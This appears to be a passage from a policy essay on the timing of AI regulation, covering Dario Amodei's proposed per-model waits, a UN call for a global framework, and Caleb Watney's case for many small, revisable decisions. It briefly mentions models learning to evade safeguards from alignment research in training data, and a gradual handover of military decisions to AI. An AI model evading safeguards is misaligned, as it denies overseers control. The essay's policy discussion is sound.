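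Unlike a single convention, the wait in Amodei's proposal would apply to each new frontier model. Waits across five generations of models would total 300 to 450 days, about as long as a typical country takes to write a constitution. Regulators could learn from one model before dealing with the next, but governments would still have to use the time. Terry (2026) says in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the proposals received a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

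International talks were at an even earlier stage. At a summit in Barbados on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). A year is slightly longer than the median time for making a national constitution, but many more governments would have to agree. If technological progress sped up tenfold, that year would contain a decade of progress at the normal rate.

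The record so far supports only a modest version of the second paradox. The frightening incident in July seems to have made it easier for people in the industry to call for limits, and one company accepted some. But four months later, Amodei was still asking Congress for binding rules. The incident may have been too small to count as a crisis in Elster's sense, since it did not threaten any government's survival. It also did not change the incentives of companies that feared falling behind if they slowed down alone.

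### Slow change and small decisions

If alarm is what gets governments to act, a slower AI transition might not be safer in every respect. People can get used to harm that arrives gradually, whereas rapid change lets them see it all at once. For example, workers might lose their bargaining power over 20 years without a response ever seeming urgent. The second paradox makes this a serious concern, because reform often stalls when institutions decay slowly.

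But slow change also gives people time to notice mistakes and correct them, as Sweden did over the two decades it spent on its 1974 constitution. MacAskill's threshold is meant to create urgency at a chosen moment and then provide time through a pause. If the panel declared an intelligence explosion that did not happen, governments might ignore the next warning. They might also put off dealing with ordinary AI problems while they waited for the panel's announcement.

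Caleb Watney, who leads public policy at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, doubts that there will be one decisive moment to prepare for. Watney's *A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions* takes its title from a 1955 essay by the mathematician John von Neumann, who saw no master plan that would make nuclear weapons and other new technologies safe. Watney expects institutions to make many decisions about AI, get some wrong and revise them as the facts change. One of his examples is AI training data. Two or three years ago, safety researchers generally wanted it to include research on alignment, the field that tries to make AI behave as people intend. Many now want to leave that research out because it can teach models to evade safeguards, so a law requiring the original practice might have done harm.

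The constitutional evidence gives his approach some support, since constitutions that are easy to amend last longer, though this finding partly reflects how researchers count amendments. Small decisions also require less agreement at any one time, and an error in one need not spoil the rest. However, small steps could add up to an outcome nobody would have chosen, such as a gradual transfer of military decisions to AI.

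Watney thinks policy tends to stand still for long periods and then change suddenly after a shock. Within a year of the Soviet Union's launch of Sputnik in 1957, for instance, the United States had created NASA and the research agency now called DARPA. He therefore wants people to prepare detailed proposals and build cross-party support for them in advance. Otherwise, he warns, legislators may respond to a shock with panic, symbolic laws or "industry-written rules". Preparing early is also the most practical lesson from the UN Charter, whose drafters had a text ready before the final conference.

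Even small preparations need someone to care about them in calm times. Watney's example is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that evaluates AI systems. He estimates it would need about $84 million a year to do the work the Trump administration's AI plan assigns to it. He sees essentially no downside to funding it, and blames the lack of funding largely on inertia, competing priorities and low political interest.
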